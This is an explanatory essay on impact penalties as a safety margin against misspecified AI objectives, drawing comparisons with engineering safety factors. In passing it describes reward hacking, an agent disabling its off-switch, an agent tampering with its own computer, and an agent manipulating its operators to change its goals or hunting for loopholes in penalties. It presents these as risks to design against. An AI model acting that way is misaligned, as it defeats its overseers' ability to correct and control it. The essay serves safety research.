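# Impact penalties as a safety margin against misspecified AI objectives

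## Impact penalties and the wrong objectives they are meant to guard against

An impact penalty is a term in the objective of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that lowers the system's score for making large changes to the world. Designers subtract it from whatever else the system is meant to maximize, so the system tends to choose the less disruptive of two ways to do a job. Most work on the idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the "agent", learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers add the penalty because the reward they specify may be wrong. Many researchers call it an "impact regularizer", after the terms that statisticians add to a model to keep it from fitting its data too closely.

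### What a stated objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a feed of videos or posts whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality takes some effort, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers tell the system to maximize revenue plus engagement quality. This sum is the proxy objective, which the system pursues in place of the true one. It is misspecified, meaning that it differs from what the designers want in a way that can do harm when the system pursues it hard. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designers to people who draft contracts, who also cannot turn everything they intend into terms that someone can carry out.

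In the model, the true value of the feed is the sum of all four scores. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose a chronological feed starts with a score of 1 on each of the two things in the proxy and 7 on each of the two outside it, and no score can fall below 0. These starting scores are invented, but the rule comes from the model. As the system optimizes harder, the feed moves down the table.

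| Strength of optimization | Revenue, engagement quality (each) | Diversity, well-being (each) | Proxy objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Moderate | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Strong | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Complete | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The objective is the same in every row. Up to the second row, the proxy works well for its designers. After that, each gain in the proxy is smaller than the loss it causes in the other two scores, and the last step raises the proxy by 0.14 points while lowering true value by almost 2 points.

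Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization of an incomplete proxy settles at some final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value, because the agent can trade any that remains for a little more of what the proxy counts. Whether overall utility then falls without limit depends on how tightly resources are constrained. Roughly, it must be impossible for any one attribute to grow without bound while overall utility stays above a fixed level. If that holds, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. The theorem assumes an agent that optimizes its proxy to the limit, which real systems at most approximate.

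The general pattern is called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The familiar wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this later reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. If very large discrepancies are common enough, counterproductive results become likely.

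*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Goodhart's law as amplifying misspecification and lists four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified. The one most relevant to powerful systems is "extremal" Goodhart, in which optimization takes the agent outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated, often with little or no warning. Good behaviour from a weaker version of a system is therefore poor evidence that a stronger version will behave well.

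Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most recorded cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign. This is some reason not to overstate the danger at present levels of capability. But they prove that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, and that specifying a safe one would take a prohibitive amount of information. In their illustration, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world to get it. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount makes outcomes both safe and valuable. An impact penalty instead leaves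 capability unchanged and reduces what the agent gains by using it on a large scale. The theorem does not establish whether this gives the same protection.

### How the idea of a general penalty arose

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard illustration of the problem. A robot must move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. Designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room contains many other things the robot could damage, including the electrical sockets and the walls, and it may not be feasible to list them all. The alternative is to penalize "change to the environment" in general. The paper gives two reasons this might work: side effects are similar across very different tasks, and a disturbance is more likely to be bad than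 good because the present state of the world may already reflect what people prefer.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017; manuscript dated 2015) defined the agent's utility as U = u − μR, where u is the utility from the task, R is the impact penalty and μ is the penalty's weight. They measured R against a world in which the AI was never switched on. One of their proposals was to compare the two worlds on millions or billions of scattered variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, reasoning that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. They also capped u so that gains on the task could not offset an ever larger penalty.

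*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) worked out a version of the impact penalty that an agent in a small simulated world could compute. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) generalized it into attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals.

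### Three choices behind every penalty

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of these proposals:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time t, $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the proxy reward that the designers wrote down, $b_t$ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and λ is the penalty weight. Subtracting a penalty differs from imposing a ban, as Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with the example of making an omelette. A rule against irreversible changes would forbid breaking the eggs, however much anyone wanted to eat. A penalty can be large enough to save a vase when there is a way around it, yet small enough to permit the omelette.

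The obvious baseline for an impact penalty is the agent's starting state, but the penalty then also counts changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it, which they call interference.

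A second candidate is the inaction baseline, the state the world would now be in had the agent done nothing from the beginning. It fixes interference but introduces another problem, called offsetting. Suppose a robot earns its reward by lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. Had the robot done nothing, the vase would be broken, so the intact vase counts as impact for as long as it stays intact. The robot therefore does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. To prevent this, Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is penalized once and gains nothing by undoing its work.

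Even this baseline has faults. Sometimes people want a system to offset the effects of its own actions. Lindner and colleagues repeat the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in a wind that will knock over a vase in the hall unless the door is closed. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, since a system driving a car on a highway would probably crash. Lindner and colleagues conclude that tasks which need continuous control still lack a safe baseline.

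If deviation is measured by how hard it is to return to the baseline state, any irreversible act incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability, which compares how easily the agent can reach each possible state from the current state and from the baseline state. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, with gains counting as zero.

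The weight λ sets how much task reward is needed to offset a given amount of impact. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward might be.

### The AUP formula

For an action a in state s, Turner and colleagues replace the original reward R with

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

where

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right| \quad\text{and}\quad \text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

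Each $R_i$ is an auxiliary reward function, a goal the agent does not pursue but whose attainability it tracks. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward, with later reward discounted, that the agent could expect on that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing. PENALTY adds up how much the action raises or lowers this expected reward, compared with doing nothing, across all auxiliary goals. SCALE is the sum of the expected rewards under inaction, and dividing by it makes the units the designer chose for the auxiliary rewards matter little.

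In a made-up example, a robot earns 1 point for carrying its box straight through a vase and 0.9 for going round it. The robot has three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 if it stands still, so SCALE is 20. Breaking the vase reduces the first goal's value to 0, which gives a PENALTY of 10 and a ratio of PENALTY to SCALE of 0.5. The detour reduces the third from 4 to 3, for a ratio of 0.05. With λ at 0.5, the direct route scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the detour scores 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.875, so the robot goes round. If λ is below about 0.22, it breaks the vase.

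The auxiliary goals need not resemble the true one. Turner and colleagues drew them at random in their experiments, so the penalty is value-agnostic, meaning it uses no information about what humans want. The approach relies on the assumption that an action that reduces an agent's ability to achieve one goal often reduces its ability to achieve others. Spilled paint on a factory floor hinders every goal that requires a clean floor, and wrecked equipment makes it harder to manufacture many kinds of product. If the assumption holds, an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the correct one once somebody has fixed the reward.

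PENALTY takes the absolute value of each change, so it penalizes the agent for becoming more able to do things as well as less able. Penalizing gains discourages the agent from preventing its own shutdown. An agent that is about to lose power can achieve almost nothing afterwards, so disabling its off-switch improves its prospects on nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone, like relative reachability, would not discourage this. The single-step formula still penalizes too little for effects that take several steps to appear, and Turner and colleagues deal with these by running a model of the world forward with and without the action.

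*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, treats AUP and relative reachability as members of one family of penalties. They differ in which goals they track and in whether gains count toward the penalty as well as losses.

### Two claims about what a penalty can do

One claim about impact penalties is that they make a powerful agent safe whatever its objective. Armstrong and Levinstein came close to this when they wrote that, given low impact, many otherwise unsafe goals become safe even with a very powerful AI. But "many" allows for exceptions, and they end with a list of unsolved problems.

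*Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* objects to the first claim because the measure would have to capture practically everything people might care about, which makes it hard to see what the penalty adds. Two examples support this objection. In one, from the review by Naiff and Goel, an AI calculates that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. In the other, Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose the reaction that produces the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and a slightly larger quantity of another by-product would be harmless. A measure that handled both cases properly would need information about human values, which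 designers can get wrong just as they can get the reward wrong.

The second claim is that a penalty is useful as an extra safeguard alongside others. Krakovna and colleagues say that their penalty is not a complete solution to side effects, and Turner and colleagues end by suggesting that misspecification may be inevitable but "need not be disastrous". A single loophole that a capable agent is sure to find would refute the first claim but not the second, which depends on whether adding the penalty reduces expected harm, given the other safeguards and how people behave once they have one more. The second claim could still be false, for instance if the penalty fails in the same circumstances as the other safeguards.

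Matthew Barnett, who has written on AI alignment, identified four possible uses of an impact measure, which depend on these claims to different degrees. One is as a regularizer, and another is as a safety protocol for testing. Both treat the penalty as a safety margin against error. As a regularizer, the penalty would make a system that is still learning what people want act timidly at first, doing laundry and dishes, and would fade as evidence accumulated that the system had understood them. As a testing protocol, the penalty restrains a system during training, while nobody yet knows what it is optimizing for, and developers need not include it in the system they finally deploy.

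A third use is to limit the influence of systems with a narrow job, such as answering questions without reshaping the world to do it. This use is closer to the first claim, because the penalty itself has to keep the system to its job. Barnett also doubted that a low-impact system could compete with systems that have no penalty. The fourth use is conceptual clarification. Even if no one ever installs a penalty, the research might be worth doing because it clarifies what it means to affect the world. The following sections examine the second claim.

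## Safety factors and safety margins in engineering

In engineering, a safety factor is the load a structure can bear divided by the load its designers expect, and a safety margin is the difference between the two. A beam that breaks at 150 tonnes and is expected to carry 100 has a safety factor of 1.5 and a safety margin of 50 tonnes. Some margins don't involve strength, such as the minimum distance air traffic controllers keep between aircraft. People also use "safety margin" more broadly for any reserve against errors that nobody can list in advance, which is the sense most relevant to impact penalties.

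People have probably always built houses and tools stronger than necessary. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, traces the practice of putting a number on the extra strength to the second half of the nineteenth century. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest record of "safety factor" is from W. J. M. Rankine's 1858 manual of mechanics, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

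### Values in use

For large aircraft in the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the safety factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise. Designers multiply the "limit load" by this factor to get the "ultimate load", which the structure has to bear without breaking. The eCFR, the code's online edition, defines the limit load in its helicopter rules as the maximum load to be expected in service. Helicopters have the same factor. The rule for large aircraft has had its present wording since 1970 and was still in the code in February 2026.

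Other fields use much larger factors. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires the suspension ropes of hoists that carry workers on building sites to have a safety factor that rises with rope speed, from 7.6 at 50 feet per minute to 10.25 at 500. Operators must also take a hoisting rope out of service once six randomly distributed wires have broken within one "lay", the length over which a strand winds once around the rope. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose code covers most pressure vessels in the United States, limits the stress in an ordinary vessel to the tensile strength of the steel divided by 3.5. Before 1999 the divisor was 4.

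The safety factors for hoists and aeroplanes multiply different loads and reflect the cost of extra strength, which is far higher in a wing than in a rope, so they don't show that a hoist is five times as safe as an aeroplane. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, find the same mixture of fact and value in the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. The rule reflects what people know about reaction times and brakes, and also a judgement about how much a quick journey is worth. They regard such a rule as a method for deciding, useful to people who lack the data or the time to find the best balance, and not as a definition of that balance.

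Toxicologists use safety factors as divisors, each accounting for a particular thing that nobody has measured. They start from the highest dose that produced no observed harm in animals. They commonly divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than mice, and by another 10 because some humans are more sensitive than others. If that dose was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in mice, the reference dose for people would be 0.5. They divide further if the animal study was short or the data have gaps, and experts can add one more divisor at their discretion.

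The toxicological rule also assumes, as Clausen and Cantwell state explicitly, that a smaller dose is never more likely to cause harm than a larger one. A similar assumption is natural for steel, because adding more usually helps. Assuming this about impact is less safe, as the earlier examples of the chemical plant and the car on the highway show.

### What the factor covers

According to the standard accounts of structural mechanics that Hansson summarizes, a safety factor compensates for five sources of failure:

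1. loads higher than the designers foresaw;
2. material with worse properties than they foresaw;
3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails;
4. ways of failing that nobody knows about;
5. human error, for instance in the design.

Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with a probability distribution. The last three items are errors in the theory or in how people applied it, and Hansson argues that no calculation can allow for them properly. An engineer could add a term for the chance that the calculation is wrong, but that term would come from the same calculation.

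A misspecified objective belongs with these last three. The designers of the video feed in the earlier example left community well-being out of the objective, which was a mistake in the design rather than bad luck in a known distribution. Engineers have long kept a reserve against mistakes in their own designs, including ones they cannot describe, and this is a reason to take the comparison with engineering seriously.

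### What a single number leaves out

Suppose a structure's capacity, R, varies from one specimen to the next with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 15, and the load on it, S, has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The safety factor, calculated from the means, is 1.5. As TU Delft's *Probabilistic Design*, an engineering textbook, points out, once R or S can take a range of values there is some probability that the structure fails. If the two are independent and normally distributed, that probability is

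$$P_f = P(R < S) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\mu_R - \mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2}}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The mean margin is 50. Its standard deviation is the square root of 15² + 20², which is 25. Failure therefore requires a result two standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of that is about 2.3%.

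If the standard deviation of the load is instead 40, the safety factor is still 1.5, but the standard deviation of the margin rises to 42.7 and the failure probability to about 12%. The table adds a third case, with a much stronger structure. It also gives the failure probability if capacity and load follow lognormal distributions with the same means and standard deviations but a longer tail of high values. The last column gives the highest possible failure probability for distributions of any shape with those means and standard deviations, calculated from Cantelli's inequality.

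| Mean capacity | Standard deviation of load | Safety factor | Failure probability, normal | Failure probability, lognormal | Upper limit, any shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20 | 1.5 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 20% |
| 150 | 40 | 1.5 | 12.1% | 11.6% | 42% |
| 250 | 20 | 2.5 | 1 in a billion | 3 in a million | 2.7% |

The first two rows show why a safety factor alone is a poor measure of safety. Design rules partly address this by carefully specifying which load to multiply. Aircraft designers, for example, multiply the maximum load expected in service, which is well above the average. If that load were 140 in the example, the structure would have to bear 210, and with the smaller spread in load, the failure probability would fall to about 5 in a million.

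Another remedy is the partial safety factor method, which Clausen and Cantwell describe. Engineers typically take a high value for the load, which the actual load exceeds only 5% of the time, and a low value for the strength, which the actual strength falls below only 5% of the time. They then increase the load and reduce the strength by separate factors, and accept the design only if the strength is still sufficient. In the first row, the low strength is about 125 and the high load about 133, so the design fails even without the factors. With the wider spread, the high load is about 166, and the design fails by more.

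### Probabilities or factors

Examples like this one persuaded some engineers to give up the safety factor. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* treats the factor as a statistical distribution and concludes that no single value has engineering significance, except as a measure of where the distribution lies. On this view, the probability of failure should replace the safety factor.

The choice between a normal and a lognormal distribution hardly matters near the middle, but far out in the tail, where safe structures have their rare failures, it changes the estimated failure probability by a factor of about 3,000 (third row of the table). Hansson reports that experimental data on materials are often too few to distinguish between plausible distributions, a problem that specialists call "distribution arbitrariness". Elishakoff describes estimates of the safety factor that do not assume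 a particular distribution. However, making no assumption about the distribution's shape can weaken the guarantee. As the last column shows, even a safety factor of 2.5 then guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 2.7%.

Hansson quotes a 1993 paper on aircraft composites in which T. L. Zhu considered design by reliability far more reasonable in theory, but expected safety factors to dominate for a while because the statistics were missing. T. V. Galambos, a professor of civil engineering, saw less conflict between the two approaches. He wrote that every designer knows a project involves uncertainties and so reasons about probability implicitly, and that safety factors have evolved from research and from experience with structures that stood or fell.

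*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that the two methods are complementary. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and for judging how effective a safety measure is. But most applications involve too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure, and safety factors remain essential for guarding against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

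This seems right, and it applies to AI systems too. Nobody can give a credible probability that a reward function omits something important, and engineers in that position rely on a reserve. But the table also shows that a reserve can give much less protection than its number suggests. A designer who sets an impact penalty without knowing how widely the harm can vary has a safety factor only in the weak sense that the second row does.

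### The O-rings of the space shuttle

The best-known misuse of the term "safety factor" came before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of them, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. Engineers had cut into a ring in tests and found that it failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. NASA concluded that it had a safety factor of three.

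The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, criticized this reasoning in his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He compared the joint to a new bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The joint was not designed to erode, so Feynman considered erosion "a clue that something was wrong."

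NASA had divided the damage that would destroy the ring by the damage it had already seen. The ratio meant little because engineers did not understand the erosion and could not say how much it varied. The erosion was worse on some flights and joints than on others, and Feynman asked why it should not one day be worse still. In terms of the table, NASA had compared two single numbers while knowing almost nothing about the spread of one of them.

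Developers could easily make the same mistake with an impact penalty. Suppose they expect a system to cause no side effects of a certain kind, but in testing it causes some, at a third of the level they consider tolerable. They might report a margin of three. Feynman's argument implies that the design has failed and that they should find the cause before relying on any margin.

### Safety reserves in machine learning

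Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, explicitly applied the idea to AI. He defines safety as reducing both the risk of serious harm, where the probabilities are known, and the uncertainty about it, where they are not. Ordinary machine learning handles only the risk, because it minimizes average error on examples that developers assume resemble the cases the system will encounter later. He therefore looks to four strategies from engineering: excluding a hazard altogether, keeping a reserve, ensuring that a system fails safely, and adding procedures such as audits and training.

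For the reserve, Varshney writes θ for whatever the developers do not know, such as how the patients at a new hospital differ from those in the training data. R(h, θ) is the expected loss of a model h if θ is the truth, and R*(θ) is the loss of the best model that someone who knew θ could have chosen. Developers then look for the h that minimizes, or keeps within bounds, one of two quantities:

$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\theta \left(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\right)$$

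The ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference to a safety margin. For a structure such as a bridge, larger values are better, but here they mean that the model might do much worse than it had to.

The choice between the ratio and the difference can change which model a developer prefers. In an invented example, new patients are either like the old ones or very different, and the best possible error rates are 2% and 10% respectively. Model A has error rates of 2% and 30%, and model B has 7% and 12%. By the ratio, A is better, because its error rate is at most 3 times the best possible, against 3.5 times for B. By the difference, B is better, because its error rate is at most 5 percentage points above the best possible, against 20 for A. A doctor with a handful of patients would probably prefer B. Varshney gives a similar reason for looking at worst cases in medical diagnosis,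 where the average over millions of predictions matters little to the few people the model will assess.

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, extend the approach to systems such as surgical robots and self-driving cars. They also treat a fairness rule as a kind of safety factor. Under this rule, the risk of harm to members of a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else.

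These formulas guard against a narrower range of errors than a bridge's safety factor does. Developers must specify the possible values of θ before maximizing over them, so the reserve covers unfamiliar patients or mislabelled data only if someone thought to include them. The loss function also stays fixed, so if it measures the wrong thing, even the most robust model will be optimized for the wrong objective. An impact penalty is meant to guard against this remaining error without requiring a list of the ways the objective might be wrong.

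### Holtman's bridge and his car factory

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, uses the example of a bridge to ask how anyone could decide that a design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with broadly human abilities, is safe enough to build. A bridge designer simulates the structure under many plausible conditions and requires that the force on every steel part stay below the steel's strength divided by, say, 3. Holtman describes the 3 as the result of adding up uncertainties, some of which can be estimated much better than others. The steelmaker can supply good figures for the beams' strength. Past records give some guidance on storms, earthquakes and traffic, but little on the extremes. Feedback is the hardest to estimate, as when wind sets the deck swinging and the traffic reacts. Holtman expects feedback to be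 even harder to estimate in an AI system that learns by interacting with people.

Engineers have to turn these uncertainties into a safety factor of 3 without a formula. Holtman says they rely on a "safety culture", by which he means a consensus within a profession about how to make decisions that science alone can't settle. The consensus covers which simulations to run, what to multiply the results by, and where an expert's gut feeling is acceptable. It also includes value judgments, such as car engineers accepting more deaths per kilometre travelled than aircraft engineers do.

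Holtman then applies the idea to an imaginary AGI agent that runs a car factory. The agent could raise its score by tampering with its own computer, so he puts the computer in a separate building with five metres of mostly empty space around it. Sensors watch the space, and the agent's reward falls if anything enters. The five metres are a literal safety margin, and choosing that distance poses the same problem as choosing the 3. He also caps the reward for making cars at twice the output he expects, a measure with no obvious parallel in a bridge, to limit what the agent can gain from breaking in.

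Reducing the load on a barrier without changing the barrier itself is a useful model for thinking about impact penalties. Armstrong and Levinstein did something similar in their low-impact design by capping the task reward.

### Margins in AI rules and company frameworks

Proposals for regulating general-purpose AI use the term more loosely. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), including Holtman, catalogued measures for people who write AI standards. In one, developers demonstrate a "margin of safety" between the current model and a plausible version of it with dangerous capabilities. They track the margin with tests on easier stand-ins for the dangerous task or on its component steps. Gipiškis and colleagues compare this to the factor of 4 or more that engineers use for fasteners on critical structures, and suggest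 that more frequent inspections can partly make up for the lack of a large margin where one is impractical. They treat "margin" and "factor" as the same thing, which matters little here because the measure doesn't specify a number.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps companies show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter decide in advance what level of severe, large-scale risk they will accept, and they have to build a safety margin into that decision. The margin should allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have failed to bring out everything it can do, and people or the model itself may get round the protections. These correspond fairly well to higher loads, imperfect theory and weaker materials on Hansson's list.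 The code doesn't set a figure like 1.5 and leaves each company to judge what margin is appropriate.

AI companies had earlier adopted buffers. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) called for tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase, with warning thresholds low enough to leave a "safety buffer" before a model became dangerous. Both companies have since revised these documents. Developers can measure computation, but how much more dangerous a model becomes with six times the effective compute is much less certain than how much more a cable stretches under six times the weight.

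All of these margins concern decisions people make about a system, such as when to test it or whether to release it, and none is a term in the system's own objective. They support the general idea of a reserve in AI safety, but are little evidence of whether an impact penalty provides one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

There is no agreed unit for measuring impact, either as a load or as a capacity. No one knows how much change the world can absorb before the change becomes harmful, and no one can find out by testing it to destruction, as an aircraft manufacturer can by bending a wing until it breaks and measuring the load. An impact measure may also rank harms in the wrong order, as in the earlier example of the planetary orbits.

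Designers can calculate something like a safety factor for a single choice. The robot in the earlier example gained 0.1 points by driving through the vase instead of around it. With λ at 0.5, the penalty was 0.225 points larger on that route. If the gain is the load and the extra penalty is the capacity, the safety factor is 2.25. If the designers had made the direct route worth 2 points instead of 1, the gain would have been 1.1, the factor would have been about 0.2, and the robot would have broken the vase. The factor therefore differs from choice to choice, and designers can calculate it only for choices they have thought of.

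Raising λ raises all of these factors in proportion, much as thicker steel strengthens a whole bridge. But if the measure does not register a certain kind of harm, the factor for that harm is zero at every value of λ. Extra steel gives some protection even against failure mechanisms that nobody has discovered, because most of them involve a force that the steel resists. A penalty is worse in this respect, because it protects against an unknown harm only if the measure happens to register it.

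The most serious difference is that where the load falls on a bridge does not depend on which beam is weakest, whereas an optimizer picks the option with the best score, and a penalty that is too low raises an option's score. Holtman argues that if an agent could gain an enormous reward by getting its operators to change its goals, it would be strongly motivated to find loopholes in any penalty for manipulating people. He therefore adjusts the reward instead, so that the agent has nothing to gain from the change.

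A rough calculation shows how much searching matters. Suppose a system has 100 ways of gaining reward at the world's expense, and the penalty has an independent 2.3% chance of being too weak to deter each one. A system that comes across one of the 100 by accident has a 2.3% chance of causing the harm, while a system that can examine them all has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that the penalty doesn't deter.

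A larger reserve helps, but how much it helps depends on the tails of the distributions, where there are almost no data and engineers trust the calculation least. For the strongest structure in the table, an agent that can try a million independent routes has about a 0.1% chance of finding a gap if the distributions are normal, but about a 96% chance if they are lognormal. The estimates differ only in the tail, which is where a search leads the system.

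Some engineering cases fall between passive loads and deliberate search. Wind, for example, can make a bridge deck oscillate at a frequency where the structure is weak, although nobody is searching for that weakness. Hansson also asks whether designers are responsible for protecting their products against criminals and terrorists, who do look for weak points. Bridge builders have not traditionally dealt with most forms of misuse, and a general safety factor on strength would be a poor defence against someone who knows which bolt to remove.

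How well the comparison holds therefore depends on the system. If the system considers few options, or if its designers have limited what it can gain, its mistakes are more like ordinary variation in load, and a penalty can work much like a safety factor. The more widely it searches, the less confident its designers can be that a margin that was adequate on average will be adequate for the option it chooses.

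Engineers also set their safety factors partly by learning from structures that failed, as Galambos observed. The divisor for pressure vessels fell from 4 to 3.5 only after decades of experience with vessels built under the older rule. AI researchers may not be able to rely on this method. They can learn from the failures of impact penalties in simulations and in weak systems, but there the agent searches least for ways around the penalty. Holtman warns that when agents are highly capable, people may not survive the discovery of some loopholes.

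## When an imperfect penalty improves the outcome and when it worsens it

The argument that an impact penalty limits damage has four premises:

1. The objective may be wrong in ways its designers have not noticed.
2. The worst consequences of a wrong objective involve large changes to the world.
3. The penalty registers those changes.
4. The useful work lost to the penalty is worth less than the harm it prevents.

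If all four premises are true, adding the penalty improves the expected outcome, even though it will sometimes fail. The first section's results on misspecified objectives are good evidence for the first premise. The other three are more open to dispute.

Lindner and colleagues give a reason to believe the second. They divide a complete reward into a part about the task and a part about how the agent should treat everything else. Designers build a system for its task, so they can usually anticipate what matters for that task. The other part has to cover everything that could happen outside the task, so designers are more likely to get it wrong. But people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for the missing part.

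This reasoning suits a cleaning robot better than a system whose job is to change a great deal. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training AI systems on human feedback, thinks the most likely disaster is gradual. In his scenario, AI makes the world change faster, people depend on AI to manage the changes, and over months or years they lose control of where the world is heading. They would then want AI to help them improve institutions and enforce agreements, which may have as much impact as the harmful actions. Christiano accepts that low impact would be a sensible aim if people had decided not to transform the world with AI and mainly feared doing so by accident. The second premise is therefore most plausible for sudden changes that nobody asked for.

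### Holding the rest of the world fixed

The model Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use for the video feed also shows what a perfect impact restriction would achieve. Without one, the system gives up every attribute the proxy omits to get more of what the proxy includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out that trade by requiring the agent to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. They also choose a proxy that equals true utility when the omitted attributes have those values. The proxy and true utility are then equal in every state the agent can reach, so any gain in one is an equal gain in the other.

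In the feed, suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 5 each. Their squares add up to 52, out of a possible 100. An unrestricted system ends with 7.07 on each of the first two and 0 on the others, which raises true value from 12 to 14.14. A system that must leave diversity and well-being at 5 can raise the first two to 5 each, for a true value of 20, the highest possible.

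The earlier example started with 1, 1, 7 and 7, whose squares already add up to 100. A system that is not allowed to change diversity or well-being can do nothing useful from there. A penalty is more flexible. The table shows where the feed ends up from this starting point if the system loses λ points of score for each point by which it lowers diversity or well-being.

| Penalty weight λ | Revenue, engagement quality (each) | Diversity, well-being (each) | True value |
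|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 18.97 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 18.97 |
| 7 or more | 1 | 7 | 16 |

The feed ends up better than it started for any λ between 1/7 and 7, so the designers can get the weight wrong by almost a factor of seven in either direction. An incomplete penalty can also help. If λ is 1 and the penalty covers diversity but not well-being, the system ends with 5.77 on each of three attributes and 0 on well-being, for a true value of 17.3. This is worse than with a complete penalty but better than with none.

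Well-being still falls to its minimum in that case, because the system can trade away anything that neither the proxy nor the penalty measures. The minimum here is 0, which limits the loss. If well-being could fall much further, this one omission could cause a larger loss than the penalty prevents elsewhere.

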